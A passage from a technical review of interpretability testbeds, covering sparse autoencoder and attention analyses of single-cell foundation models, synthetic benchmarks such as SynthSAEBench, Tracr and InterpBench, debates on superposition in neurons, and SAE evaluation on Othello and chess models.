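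This produced 96,892 links across four combinations of model, SAE and cell type. In one link, removing a Geneformer feature for DNA repair weakened a feature for the DNA damage response in the next layer. In the main Geneformer run, 31,176 links had a label at both ends, and in 52.9% of these the two ends shared at least one database term.

The preprint describes that share as far above chance but gives no chance rate. In the journal version, which has the same title, Kendiukhov estimated this rate by permuting the data while preserving the configuration of the links. The shares in the four conditions ranged from 50.9% to 68.5%, or 2.9 to 6.2 times the permuted rate, so the chance rate was somewhere between 8% and 24%.

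Kendiukhov's choice of starting features also inflated the headline figure. These features had the most labels, and a feature with dozens of labels easily shares one with another feature. For 20 starting features picked at random, the share fell to between 21.5% and 26.3%, still 2.5 to 3.1 times the permuted rate. The connection with biology is real, but about half as strong as it first appeared. Choosing features by label can also miss influential ones. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traced every feature in a Geneformer layer and found that 8 of the 20 most connected had no label.

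Two features that share a term concern the same process, but the genes of one do not necessarily control the genes of the other. To test for control, Kendiukhov converted the links into predictions about pairs of genes and compared 282,250 of these predictions with the knockdown data. The predicted direction of change was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predicted and measured sizes of the changes were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.038). For 36 of 599 knocked-down genes, the predicted targets were over-represented among the genes that responded, but about 30 would pass the significance threshold by chance.

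The tracing could still be correct despite these results. The links describe how Geneformer computes, while the knockdowns show what happens in cells, so the poor agreement means the causal links inside the model don't match those in the cell. The journal version therefore calls the links "model-internal".

### Attention scores and co-expression

The original papers on Geneformer and scGPT present attention as a way to infer gene networks. An attention head gives each pair of genes a weight, which determines how much information moves from one to the other. Researchers have often taken a large weight as a sign that one gene regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this interpretation on the knockdown data in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*.

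For each knocked-down gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention weights and used AUROC to measure how well the ranking separated genes that changed from genes that did not. A random ranking scores 0.5. One comparison used the correlation between the activities of the knocked-down gene and the possible target. Another used only the possible target's average activity, its variance and how often its count is zero. These statistics contain no information about which gene the experimenters knocked down.

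| Score used to predict which genes change | K562 cells | RPE1 (retinal) cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Three gene statistics combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Effect of adding attention to the statistics | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Some genes vary a lot and respond to almost any disturbance, so identifying them is enough to predict most of the changes. Adding attention does not improve these predictions in either cell line, so its advantage over correlation in RPE1 cells is not evidence of regulation. Attention also did worse than correlation, scoring 0.55 against 0.65, in a dataset where experimenters had raised the activity of genes instead of lowering it.

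Kendiukhov then ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they recovered the regulator-target pairs in TRRUST, and zeroed the top 50. The AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not statistically significant. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a statistically significant drop. So the heads that best matched known regulation were no more important than others for this task.

The preprint concludes that attention captures co-expression and not regulation. The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), claims only that attention adds nothing to simple gene statistics for predicting the effects of a perturbation. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because predicting those effects is a different task from identifying direct regulators. A true target may hardly change if the cell compensates, and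 a non-target gene may change because it responds to many perturbations.

Attention carries some signal for recovering TRRUST pairs. One late layer of Geneformer reached an AUROC of 0.694 in brain tissue, and calculating the scores separately for groups of similar cells improved the recovery of known pairs by up to 1.85 times. It is unclear how much of this signal is a by-product of gene activity. In K562 cells, attention lost about 76% of its above-chance score after Kendiukhov removed what the gene statistics could explain, but it kept 97% in another analysis in the same preprint.

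Still, the knockdown data showed that it is unreliable to treat these models' attention weights as a map of gene regulation, a popular interpretation. This supports Kendiukhov's argument, because the weights look biologically sensible and researchers could have kept interpreting them this way without an outside check.

### A weak method or a model that never learned it?

As with a binding site that no SAE feature matches, the regulatory logic could be missing from the model, or the method could have failed to find it. Kendiukhov concludes that it is missing from the model, Geneformer, mainly because of a control experiment in the SAE atlas. K562 is a single cell line with limited variety in its transcription factors, so the SAEs might have had too little to learn from. Kendiukhov retrained them on a mixture of K562 and immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of transcription factors with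 a specific response rose from 3 to 5 out of 48, but none of the original three were among the five, so the increase looks more like chance than an improvement.

The control rules out one defect of the method, a lack of variety in the training cells. It does not test other dictionary sizes, other levels of sparsity, or the decision to define each feature by its top 20 genes. The test also had limited data, with only 20 cells for each knockdown and an average of 2.5 features responding. An SAE that could not capture regulation would have given the same result regardless of how much regulation the model had learned.

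The attention study adds support for the same conclusion by using a different method. Its journal version includes a positive control, in which the evaluation detected a regulatory signal that Kendiukhov had planted in synthetic data. The control shows that the scoring works, but not that attention would reveal regulation in a model that had learned it. To test that, researchers need a model trained on cells whose regulatory network they know completely.

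Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They point out that real perturbation data rarely come with reliable regulatory ground truth, so they simulated cells with 128 genes and a regulatory network they had specified. They trained scGPT from scratch on 8 million simulated cells, attached STATE, a network that predicts the effects of perturbations, and trained the combination on simulated perturbations of every gene. They explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network and divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs.

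This design let the researchers locate a failure, because they could compare the true network with the simulated data, the model's predictions and the LRP scores. The changes in the data matched the network much better than the model's predictions did, so the model had not learned everything the data contained. LRP scores for the perturbation input matched the network about as well as the predictions did. Most of the shortfall in this case therefore seems to come from the model rather than from LRP.

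A second kind of LRP score measures how much the perturbed gene's normal activity contributes to each prediction. It identified direct links better than chance, but did not identify whether a link raises or lowers its target.

The results depended heavily on the choice of control. In one test, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues imitated an analyst who knows only which of the six most strongly changed genes are direct targets. The LRP scores clearly beat randomly chosen targets and shuffled perturbations, but did not beat rewired networks in which each gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. The scores favoured genes that change a lot without distinguishing the direct targets among them, much as gene variance does in Kendiukhov's data.

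In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) used simulated data with known underlying variables to test when SAEs recover them. Schuster then applied SAEs to pretrained single-cell models, where the SAEs could find and steer important biological processes.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (ICLR 2026) supports Kendiukhov's positive findings. It describes SAE features in Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation for both biological signals and technical ones, which come from how a sample was processed. Adjusting features reduced unwanted technical effects in the models' output while preserving the biological signal. This is evidence that the models use these features, but it does not address gene regulation. The study also identifies a gap in the ground truth. Pathway databases have no entries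 for laboratory artefacts, so a feature that detects one perfectly may count as unlabelled.

### Simple baselines

A model that has learned how genes control one another should be able to do things that simple statistics cannot. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) compared several single-cell foundation models with scTOP, a method that needs no neural network. scTOP converts each cell's counts into ranks and averages the cells of each known type into a reference profile. It then assigns a new cell to the profile it resembles most, after correcting for similarities between the profiles.

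One task was to label testis cells from one mammal using labelled cells from another, across eight species. scTOP, a simple method, had an average F1 of 0.679, compared with 0.639 for Geneformer and 0.515 for TranscriptFormer, a newer model. TranscriptFormer did slightly better than a simple pipeline at naming human cell types, with 0.911 against 0.887. Because the simple methods beat or came close to these models, a high score on these tasks is poor evidence of deeper biological knowledge.

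Souza and Mehta also examined associations between genes and five transcription factors. For each factor, they selected the cells in which it was most active and looked for genes that were active unusually often in those cells. STRING supported 63% of the associations found this way, the same share as for those generated with TranscriptFormer. Among the 25 strongest associations for each factor, it supported 75% from the simple method and 62% from TranscriptFormer. STRING records associations between proteins, not regulation, so these results don't show that either method can find regulators. But they do show that the kind of evidence developers have used to promote TranscriptFormer can be obtained from the data without a large model.

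Predicting the effect of a perturbation is harder, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite three recent benchmarks in which single-cell models do not consistently beat simpler methods. Their own model predicted the strongest responses reasonably well, but its typical error over all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a baseline that always predicted the average perturbed cell.

*From Observation to Insight* takes evidence of this kind to mean that the obstacle lies in training, because models can predict well without learning the mechanism, and later analysis cannot extract a mechanism the model did not learn. Kendiukhov could reply that outputs show only a little of what a model contains, but the internal evidence of regulation is also weak. Together, the output and internal evidence make it likely that Geneformer learned little about regulation. The case against scGPT is less complete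 because Kendiukhov did not run the SAE knockdown test on it and Souza and Mehta did not include it.

This makes single-cell models a useful check on biological claims but a poor way to rank interpretability methods, since even a perfect method would find almost nothing if the model had learned almost nothing about gene regulation. Protein models are better testbeds. Souza and Mehta suggest this is because a protein's sequence contains nearly all the information that determines its shape, whereas RNA counts are noisy and omit much of what determines a cell's identity, including signals from its surroundings.

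## Models whose answer is written in advance

The Geneformer results left some doubt about whether the model or the method had failed. Researchers can remove that doubt by building the answer into the model before they test a method on it. They can choose the features that the model's activations encode or the steps of the algorithm that it computes. Either way, they have complete ground truth about the model itself.

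### Five features in two dimensions

The smallest testbed for features is the network in which Elhage and colleagues produced superposition. Its input x is a list of feature strengths. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer numbers, and the transpose of the same matrix expands it again:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, with larger penalties for errors in more important features. The numbers in h are the activations. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so the learned directions can be read from W after training.

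With five features and two dimensions, W has two rows and five columns. If every column has length one, the entries of WᵀW are the cosines of the angles between columns. In the pentagon these are 1 for a feature with itself, 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for features that are not neighbours. When only feature 1 is present, with strength 1,

WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

ReLU removes the negative entries, and a bias of −0.31 also removes the two neighbours, which leaves (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Only the active feature remains, but it is weaker, and longer columns can make up for most of the reduction.

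The error can be worse when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 3 both have strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. The output is then (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0), which omits both features that are present and includes one that is absent. Two or more features occur together in about 8% of inputs when each is absent 90% of the time, and in 26% when each is absent 80% of the time. This helps explain why the pentagon forms only when features are rare.

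The same example shows how an SAE can go wrong. An SAE could reconstruct these activations perfectly from feature 2 alone, with one active entry instead of the true two. The true answer also reconstructs them perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the wrong answer because it has fewer active entries, and only someone who knows x can detect the error.

### Synthetic activations at scale

A pentagon is too small to show which SAE design is better. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispensed with the network and generated activations directly:

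1. They drew 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space and adjusted them slightly to reduce the overlaps. On average, a direction and its nearest neighbour still have a cosine of about 0.15.
2. For each sample, they drew one random number per feature and switched the feature on if its number exceeded a threshold. The threshold depends on how common the feature should be. The random numbers are correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
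3. They gave each active feature a random strength, typically between 4 and 5.
4. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 family trees. A feature can fire only if its parent fires, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and only one child of the same parent can fire at a time.
5. They multiplied each direction by its strength and added the results, plus a constant offset.

A few features are very common and most are rare. On average, 34 are active in a sample.

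Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score an SAE on explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and on two measures that require knowing the true features. The first pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature and averages the cosines between the paired directions. The second treats each SAE feature as a detector of the true feature nearest to it in direction and calculates its F1 score. Their recommended SAE has 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because they think SAEs for language models are also always too small. An SAE that is too small tends to blend several true features into one.

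SynthSAEBench compares five SAE designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations from small subsets of their features, had the best F1 (about 0.88) and matched the true feature directions best, but their explained variance was poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but did poorly on the other two measures. The same pattern appears in SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs on language models. SynthSAEBench also reproduces a near tie between two standard designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and a trade-off in which recall rises and precision falls as more SAE features are active.

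Another finding from language models is that probes detect concepts better than SAE features do. On the synthetic data, probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974. A linear classifier can therefore read the information from the activations, but the SAEs fail to recover all of it. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, whereas an SAE feature counted as firing at any value above zero.

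These agreements are the main evidence that results on SynthSAEBench carry over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the patterns in advance and chose the benchmark's settings, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The patterns still held when they changed the correlations, feature frequency and the depth of the family trees. One ranking changed when strengths varied widely, with the plain SAE with an L1 sparsity penalty matching the true directions best. Nobody knows how much strengths vary in a real language model, so that ranking remains open.

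The benchmark also showed why Matching Pursuit SAEs do so well at reconstruction. An ordinary encoder scores all features at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses the direction that best fits the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder a fixed number of times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the width of the space from 1,536 dimensions down to 256, which makes the directions overlap more. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance. The Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, but their F1 and their match with the true directions got worse. When directions overlap this much, one of them usually fits the remainder whether or not its feature is present, much as feature 2 fits the sum of features 1 and 3 in the pentagon. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers would have seen only the better reconstruction.

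### High reconstruction, few true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the limit imposed by a small dictionary. Their synthetic activations combine 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and they gave each SAE 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones.

In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 had a cosine above 0.8 with any SAE feature. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features, although its design is only slightly different. TopK keeps exactly 20 features in every sample, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per sample over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter rule makes it harder for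 training to settle on a different set of directions.

In the other version, the frequencies differed by a factor of thousands, which is closer to what researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These figures look far worse than an F1 of 0.88, partly because the benchmarks average over different things. SynthSAEBench averages over SAE features, so a true feature that the SAE misses does not lower the score. Korznikov and colleagues average over true features, so each missed feature does lower it. An SAE that found only the common features would therefore score well on SynthSAEBench's measure but badly on theirs. The 100-dimensional space is also more crowded, with a typical cosine of about 0.36 between nearest neighbours. Crowding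 alone can't explain the failures, though, because TopK succeeded in the same space when all features were equally common.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real language models, which have no answer key, and asked whether the usual scores could distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one. They built three baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder SAE, the directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
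- In the Frozen Encoder SAE, the encoder's weights stay random, so the SAE can learn the threshold for each feature and the decoder's directions but not which pattern activates the feature.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

| Score on real activations | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
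| Accuracy of machine-written labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few SAE features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn far enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, so it can learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.6 is lower than the 0.8 in the synthetic test, but the usual scores barely reflect the difference. This is a good reason to prefer testbeds with an answer key, and to add a random baseline where no key exists. Lu and colleagues took a similar precaution with proteins by labelling a feature only if it outperformed an untrained dictionary.

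### A program compiled into weights

For algorithms, the most complete key comes from Tracr, the compiler by Lindner and colleagues. A transformer keeps a list of activations for every position in the text, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Besides attention heads, a transformer has MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Tracr compiles programs in RASP, a language with one type of operation for attention heads and another for MLP layers. The program for the running fraction of tokens equal to "x" needs three lines:

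```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

Tracr first turns the program into a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into a ready-made MLP or attention block and arranges the blocks in layers. Finally, it gives every variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and calculates the weights. For the input "x a c x", the variables appear in this order:

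| Component | What it adds to the residual stream | Values at the four positions |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | Token, position and a constant (12 dimensions) | |
| Attention layer 1 | Nothing | |
| MLP layer 1 | is_x (1 dimension) | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention layer 2 | frac_prevs (1 dimension) | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 |
| MLP layer 2 | Nothing | |

The selection in the second line has no dimension of its own because it becomes the attention pattern in layer 2. The two empty layers are there because the architecture has to start with attention and then alternate between MLP and attention layers.

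The empty layers help score methods that search for circuits. Such a method should return MLP layer 1, attention layer 2 and the connections through them from input to output. Returning attention layer 1, which is empty, is a false positive. Lindner and colleagues report that other researchers soon used Tracr to evaluate ACDC, a method that tests connections by removing them one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output.

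Compiled networks are very tidy because each variable has its own dimensions. To make them less tidy, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all other weights unchanged. The running-fraction network needed only about 6 dimensions, instead of 14, to perform as well as before. When they compressed it to 8, the token "x", is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept their own dimensions, the unneeded tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, and the position variables overlapped. This agrees with the toy model, where unimportant features disappear and features that do not occur together share space.

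The result was different for a second program, which sorts numbers. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the variable for each number's target position. The compiled network has a separate slot for each possible position, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. Compression made the model more realistic, but the network no longer followed the original program exactly, so the program was no longer a fully accurate description of how the network worked.

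### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that a method tuned on Tracr's networks might be badly tuned for ordinary ones, because most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero and no features are in superposition. They address both problems by training new networks and checking throughout that they follow the program.

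The researchers assign one component of the new network to the program's variable is_x, then train the network by swapping activations. Suppose the network reads "x a c x". They replace that component's activations with those it produced for "a a a a", and make the corresponding swap in the program. This sets is_x to 0 at every position, so the program's running fraction is 0 throughout, even though the input contains two x's. They penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.

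This leaves a loophole, because a component with no assigned variable could do part of the work without ever undergoing a swap. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the activations of unassigned components too and penalise any change in the output. The full loss is

loss = error with no swap + error after swaps in assigned components + w × error after swaps in unassigned components

where the weight w is between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. For the 16 main networks, training continued until both kinds of swap gave the right output in every validation case.

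Of the 86 networks in InterpBench, 85 follow RASP programs, including 59 from TracrBench. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in GPT-2, an older language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once.

The weights of InterpBench networks are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's weights are. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that ACDC had rejected at various thresholds and measured the drop in accuracy on 11 tasks. The InterpBench networks matched ordinary networks more closely than the Tracr networks did. This is reasonable evidence that InterpBench networks are realistic tests for circuit-finding methods, although nobody knows the true circuits of the ordinary networks.

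InterpBench's answer key lists which heads and MLP layers carry which variable, but not how their weights compute it, and it applies only to inputs like those used in training. Gupta and colleagues add that each network performs a single task and has too few features to show superposition. SynthSAEBench does have superposition, but its models don't implement a known algorithm.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks and the GPT-2 circuit to evaluate five circuit-finding techniques. ACDC did clearly better than a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). The comparison had been much less clear in earlier work, which relied on circuits that people had identified by hand. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every removal's effect at once, performed poorly. This fits existing doubts about the method, since a single gradient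 can poorly predict the effect of a large change. A variant that averages the gradients over several points between two inputs was competitive with ACDC.

### Are these models built to suit the methods?

SynthSAEBench builds in the assumption behind SAEs, and InterpBench does much the same for circuit-finding methods. Those methods assume that a limited set of components performs the task, and Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench networks until this was true. A method may therefore score well only because it shares the benchmark's assumption.

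The reply is that these tests are informative mainly when a method fails. Lindner and colleagues call them a minimum bar, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso express the same idea as a lower bound. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use this argument against a common excuse for SAEs' poor results on language models, that the features there may not be linear. In the synthetic data all features are linear and every SAE design still makes mistakes, so the designs themselves must have faults. A better design still might not be enough on a real model, where the features may also be nonlinear.

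The argument is sound only if the testbed is no harder than a real network in any way that affects the method. Tracr may not meet this condition, because a method with sensible settings for ordinary weights could fail on a network whose weights are mostly zero. SynthSAEBench might not meet it either, because its feature directions are random, whereas training might arrange related features in an orderly way that makes them easier to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the number of features, the correlations or the amount of superposition, since nobody knows the true values for language models.

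Recent evidence also casts doubt on the linear assumption. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that, when added to a language model's activations, made it perform a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each produced one behaviour but together produced an unrelated third. In SynthSAEBench, by contrast, a stronger activation means more of the same feature, and the sum of two directions means both features are present.

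Hewitt found these directions by optimising for this result, so the experiments show how a model can respond to an artificial input, not how it stores its own features. Hewitt sees no principled reason to think directions from SAEs are more natural, and accepts that some directions may still be linear. If Hewitt is right, a good score on SynthSAEBench is weaker evidence than it seems, though a bad score is still a bad sign.

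### How much superposition do real networks have?

The toy model predicts that a network with too little space will pack unrelated features together. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged this prediction for real networks. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1, an image model that was the source of well-known examples of neurons with unrelated meanings, over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car where a larger network had several more specific neurons.

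Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

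The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers to zero raised its loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

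*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

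These results weaken the original evidence for superposition, which came largely from neurons that seemed to have unrelated meanings. They matter less for SynthSAEBench because SAEs often read the residual stream rather than the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

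A rough count supports this distinction. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers of 9,216 neurons, about 240,000 in total, which all write to a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. If each neuron had a single meaning and its own direction, there would be about 100 directions per dimension. Even if nine in ten neurons duplicated another's direction, there would still be about ten per dimension. Neurons with clear meanings can therefore coexist with heavy superposition in the residual stream, and may require it.

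In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that features sharing a narrow residual stream can appear strongly connected even if they never interact on real text. They trained a one-layer transformer to study these connections, which are useless or harmful to the model. Tracr's networks cannot test whether a method for finding circuits mistakes such connections for real ones, because their variables never share a dimension.

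The neuron findings suggest that SynthSAEBench has more overlap than necessary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a level similar to what they would expect if Gemma-2-2B had a billion features. If the true number were closer to 240,000, their formula would give a cosine of about 0.10 between nearest neighbours instead of 0.15. The difference is modest because overlap grows very slowly with the number of features. Width has a larger effect, and they calculate that even ten trillion features would overlap by less than 0.10 in 6,000 dimensions. For large models, the 1,536-dimensional version of the benchmark, with a cosine of roughly 0.10, is therefore a fairer test than the standard one. The 0.36 in Korznikov and colleagues' data is much too high, so their 7–9% is a poor estimate of what SAEs recover from a language model.

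The number of features active at once may be unrealistic in the opposite direction. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is thousands of neurons in each layer, compared with 34 active features in SynthSAEBench. The study did not examine what the neurons mean, and many of them may contribute to the same feature. But if even a small fraction represent separate features, real activations are much less sparse than the synthetic ones and harder for an SAE to decompose.

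## Models trained on Othello and chess

A network trained on board game moves falls between the synthetic testbeds and the protein models. It learns from data and nobody chooses its features, but a short program can use the game's rules to label every square correctly in any number of positions.

### Moves in, legal moves out

Two players play Othello on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the current state of the board requires the whole list of moves.

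In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token is the name of a square, such as "E3", and the network learns only to predict the next one. It never receives the board or the rules, and nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to C5. Because the games are random, there is no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

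Training reduced the network's rate of illegal top predictions from 93% to 0.01%. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02%. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to other architectures in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learned the board layout.

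### Why "mine" worked and "black" did not

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the board by training one probe per square to predict from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer of the network, while probes with an extra nonlinear layer got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

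In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. The accuracy of the best linear probe rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

Suppose the activations have a direction whose value for a certain square is +1 if the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and a white disc gives the reverse. Over a whole game, both colours produce both values, so no threshold can separate them. A nonlinear probe can succeed by combining the value with whose turn it is.

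Representing the board in terms of "mine" and "theirs" makes sense in hindsight, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. But the researchers who wrote the first answer key did not think of it, which shows that even a complete and exact answer key can use the wrong terms. Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

### Editing the board

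To test whether the network uses the board to choose moves, both groups changed the represented board and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Nanda and colleagues did it with a single addition in each layer:

h′ = h + αw

where h is the list of activations, w is the probe's direction for the new content of one square, and α sets the strength. Adding the "mine" direction for a square that holds an opponent's disc should make the network predict the moves that would be legal if the disc were the player's own.

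If the altered board has N legal moves, the error is the number of legal moves missing from the network's top N predictions plus the number of illegal moves in those predictions. The average error was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it. It was 0.02 when the edit erased a disc instead of changing its owner. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results with a more complicated edit based on their nonlinear probes. Their edits also worked on boards that legal play can never produce, reducing the error from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network cannot have been recalling positions from training.

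These experiments are the main reason to score SAEs on a game rather than a protein database. They show that Othello-GPT encodes and uses the board state, so an SAE that fails to recover it has missed information the model uses.

### Two ways to score an SAE on a board

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) were the first to turn networks trained on Othello and chess into a benchmark for SAEs, in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They used Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same design, which was trained on 16 million human games and predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

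The ground truth for these models is a list of board state properties. Each property, such as "there is a white knight on f3", is a function *g* that takes a board and returns 1 or 0. Both boards have 64 squares, so the 12 kinds of chess piece give 768 properties and the two kinds of Othello disc give 128. The chess list also includes some properties that matter for strategy, such as whether a piece is pinned.

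The first score, coverage, measures whether each property has an SAE feature of its own. As in InterPLM, a feature is "on" above a fraction *t* of its highest activation. Then

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(feature i at threshold t, property g)

where the sum runs over all properties *g* in the list G, and the maximum is over all features *i* and thresholds *t*.

The second score, reconstruction, measures whether the features together reveal the whole board. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues listed for each feature all the properties that it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property was true whenever any feature listed for it was on. The score is

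reconstruction = average over test positions of F1(predicted board, true board)

where empty squares do not count.

A small example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose "D3 is mine" is true in 40 of 100 positions. One SAE has four narrow features that split these 40 positions evenly, with no overlap, and never fire elsewhere. Each might respond to a different pattern of discs that includes D3. Another SAE has one broad feature that fires in all 40 positions and in 10 others.

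| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Used for reconstruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each narrow feature | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Yes |
| The broad feature | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | No |

The first SAE adds only 0.40 to coverage but fills in D3 correctly every time. The second adds 0.89 but never fills in D3, because its precision is below 0.95.

### The gap between SAEs and probes

The best scores on the two trained networks were:

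| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

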